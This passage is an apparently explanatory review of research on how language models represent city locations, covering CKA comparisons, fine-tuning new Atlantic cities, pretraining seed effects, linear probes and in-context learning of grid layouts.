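If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation between the two models' values. Suppose one model gives three cities the values −1, 0 and 1. Its CKA with a model that gives them 1, 0 and −1 is 1, because a mirror image preserves the arrangement. Its CKA with a model that swaps the last two cities, giving −1, 1 and 0, is 0.25.

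Between models trained on different single tasks, CKA was as low as 0.48, even excluding the models that failed to learn crossing. When each model learned two or three tasks, the average rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even for models with no task in common. Models trained on the same two tasks from different random starts averaged at least 0.89, so training on different tasks produced representations almost as similar as training on the same ones. Models could also learn crossing when they trained on it with any other task. Park plotted the hidden states of a model trained on all seven tasks along the directions in which they varied most, without using the coordinates to choose those directions. The plot looked like a world map.

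### A hundred new cities in the Atlantic

Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and taught them to the seven-task model through one task at a time. Each training set had 100,000 questions involving at least one new city, 20,000 of the original questions to limit forgetting, and a few questions of every kind about old cities.

The score for each task is 0 if the model does no better on the new cities than before fine-tuning, and 1 if it does as well on them as on the old cities. For numerical answers the scale is logarithmic. If the error on new cities started at 1,000 and the error on old cities is 10, reducing the error on new cities to 100 gives a score of 0.5.

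Training on angles improved answers about the new cities on all the other tasks, while training on distances improved only answers about distance. A lack of information can't explain the difference, because three distances to known cities that aren't in a line can fix a point on a flat map, and each new city appeared in about 1,000 questions.

Park also trained the model on every pair of tasks. If the two sets of questions don't interfere, the model should do at least roughly as well on each task as the better of the two models trained on a single task. Models trained on pairs that included distance often did worse than this. Each pair contained as many questions of each kind as the single-task training had, so adding distances must have interfered with what the model learned from the other task. The same happened with a model that had about four times as many parameters.

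Distance also had the arrangement with the lowest CKA with the others when models learned one task each. Pairs of tasks with higher CKA tended to show better transfer to the new cities. This relationship is puzzling because the fine-tuned model had learned all seven tasks together and seemed to use one map for them. Park suggests that training on distances stores new cities in directions of the hidden state that the other tasks don't use.

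### Applying an old probe to new cities

To test whether the new cities had joined the model's existing map, Park fitted a linear probe on 4,000 old cities and applied it, without refitting, to the new ones. If they had, the probe that reads Lisbon's position should also work for a new city in the Atlantic. The errors were nearly ten times as large when distance was one of the two training tasks as when it wasn't. For example, the probe put the new cities roughly where they belonged when the model had been trained on angle and compass questions, but failed completely when it had been trained on distance and perimeter questions.

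When a probe was fitted on old and new cities together, the difference looked small in a two-dimensional plot. Such a probe can learn extra weights for the directions the new cities occupy, so it can place all the cities on one map even if the model represents the old and new cities separately. A test of whether new places have joined the model's existing representation should therefore exclude them from the probe's training data.

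Park trained another model with the 100 cities present from the start, to test whether the middle of an ocean is simply a hard place to represent. The probe located these cities as accurately as any other city. The architecture could represent them, so the failure came from how fine-tuning added them.

A clean map in a probe plot shows how the model represents places now, but not whether further training will use that map. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the loss most easily, and those changes can bypass the structure the model uses to answer existing questions.

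Park notes that the models were small and that the link between CKA and transfer is only a correlation. Raising a task's CKA might not make new cities transfer better. The general claim about "divergent" tasks also rests on distance alone, the only task with this problem. Distance is an odd exception, because perimeter is a sum of distances and did not have the problem. The format of distance questions may matter as much as their geometry, and testing several versions of the task would help separate the two effects.

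### The luck of pretraining

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, used nearly the same world to ask how much depends on the model before fine-tuning. They trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then taught each model a new task about familiar cities, calculating the signed angle between two lines. Each training question used cities either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test questions mixed the two groups.

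The models' median accuracy was 89% on new questions of the kind they were trained on. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' losses at the end of pretraining were within 5% of one another. Only 62 of the 278 models scored above 20.5%, a threshold set just above the best score of models that had never seen a statement linking the two groups. Park's four seeds are few by comparison, and the distance experiment would be worth repeating on many more pretrained models.

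Yang and Park also intervened on the representations. In one experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates to the hidden states throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%, but stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities. In another, they trained two poor models to imitate the hidden states of one of the best, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The poor models reached 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's predictions instead left them near 7%, even though their predictions became more like the good model's. So the arrangement of the cities in the hidden states affects what a model can learn later, in a way that can't be seen from the model's current answers.

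The most relevant experiment for new places used models that had formed two separate maps because their pretraining kept the two groups of cities apart. Yang and Park then fine-tuned one on all seven original tasks, using questions that linked the groups and so supplied the missing information. The maps spread into each other but didn't merge. After fine-tuning, the average accuracy on mixed signed angles was 11%, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. The seven tasks included angle and compass questions, which transfer well, so including such tasks isn't always enough. But the seven also included distance, and the study doesn't show what would have happened without it.

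Training a model to imitate the hidden states of a second model that has a joint map brought the groups of places together to some extent. But a second model that already has the right map is rarely available for a new place.

### Evidence from larger models

Yang and Park repeated only part of this work in language models. They used Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which each exist in ten versions that differ only in their random seeds. The researchers taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. They then asked which country a person lived in, using people for whom the models had not been trained on that question. The weakest 160M version's accuracy rose from 22% to 40% when it was trained to imitate a stronger version's hidden states in a late layer, compared with 26% when it was trained to stay close to its own hidden states. The results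 in the 410M model were similar. Because the task involves chains of facts rather than positions, these results support the idea that pretraining leaves some models better prepared for fine-tuning, but not the finding about distances.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation the model had already learned, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. If "crab" replaces "Europe", they train the model to answer "crab" for Paris, without mentioning continents, and test whether it also answers "crab" for Munich. The 70 relations included the latitude and longitude bands of 300 towns.

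Fine-tuned models tended to be more accurate on relations whose original answers a linear probe could read more accurately from the hidden states before fine-tuning. The correlation across relations was 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original answers, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the names were. Recall was a weaker predictor than probe accuracy. When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong animal, the original answer corresponding to that animal was among the probe's top three more often than expected by chance.

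This qualifies the lesson from Park's experiment. When a property of places the model already knows is easy to read from its hidden states, that is a good sign that fine-tuning can build on it. The new Atlantic cities had no position in the hidden states, so fine-tuning had to create one. A probe may also predict fine-tuning accuracy less well across models than across relations. Among the 278 city models, the performance of a linear probe for the new task's answer had a correlation of only 0.32 with accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning.

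An older experiment seems to contradict Park, because training on distances combined with directions did transfer to very different questions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from these places. After about 5,000 examples per place, the models could often say which city each place was, name its country and describe its food, although no training example mentioned these things.

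But City 50337 was Paris, and the other four places were also famous cities. A model could succeed by connecting a new name to a place it already represented, without adding a location to its representation of space. Even then, distance estimates got worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden place. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to trouble producing distances outside the range of the training data. That explanation is plausible, but it also means that the models didn't use their existing information about Paris for every question. To replicate Park's test more closely, researchers could invent a town in an empty part of the Atlantic, train a large model on its distances from real cities, and ask the model for directions.

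### Learning a layout from the prompt

A model can also learn a layout from its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *ICLR*, a paper with the same first author as the city experiments, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a 4×4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of the words visited. As the list grew, the model's average hidden states for the words came to form a grid. Neighbouring words came closest together shortly before the model became good at predicting a legal next step.

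The new arrangement didn't always replace what the words already meant. When the researchers placed the days of the week in a new order on a ring, the two strongest directions in the hidden states still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the performance. An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that copies earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random walk, this always gives a legal step, even without a map. Removing the heads in these circuits made the predictions much worse.

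Copying might even produce some of the grid pattern. To copy this way, the model has to combine information about each word with information about the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaging over many visits would then make the hidden states of neighbouring words more alike. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does more than copy. They mixed walks from two layouts in one prompt and found both layouts in the hidden states at once, in directions at right angles to each other. Patching and steering this information changed which layout the predictions followed, while control edits of the same size did not. They conclude that copying and a representation of the layout probably work in parallel.

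In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a layout for another task, a question close to Park's about new cities. They tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two steps below it. The model then had to apply the rule to another word.

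The models formed the layout but could rarely use it outside the walk. Their best results were about 40% on 4×4 grids, and most other settings were worse. For one-step rules this is weak evidence of a map, because choosing at random among neighbours seen in the walk would score about 30%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the 4×4 grids, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The hidden states looked less like a grid in the examples than during the walk.

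GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write out their reasoning, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The two Gemini models that Lepori and colleagues tested with explicit coordinates were almost always right.

Models don't always learn layouts better from prompts than from fine-tuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods using the same information and found that learning from the prompt can generalise more flexibly, with some exceptions, but their tests were not about maps. For the hidden cities, Treutlein and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked and prompting essentially failed. That comparison was uneven because the prompts contained at most 200 examples and GPT-3.5 could not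 reason in writing, although going from 10 examples to 200 had made little difference.

Lampinen and Chaudhry also had models draw inferences from information in the prompt and added these to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. A model could read a new town's distances from known cities, work out directions and angles in writing, and then be trained on those answers. Park's results suggest trying this both with and without the original distances, because the distances might interfere with what the model learns from the angles.
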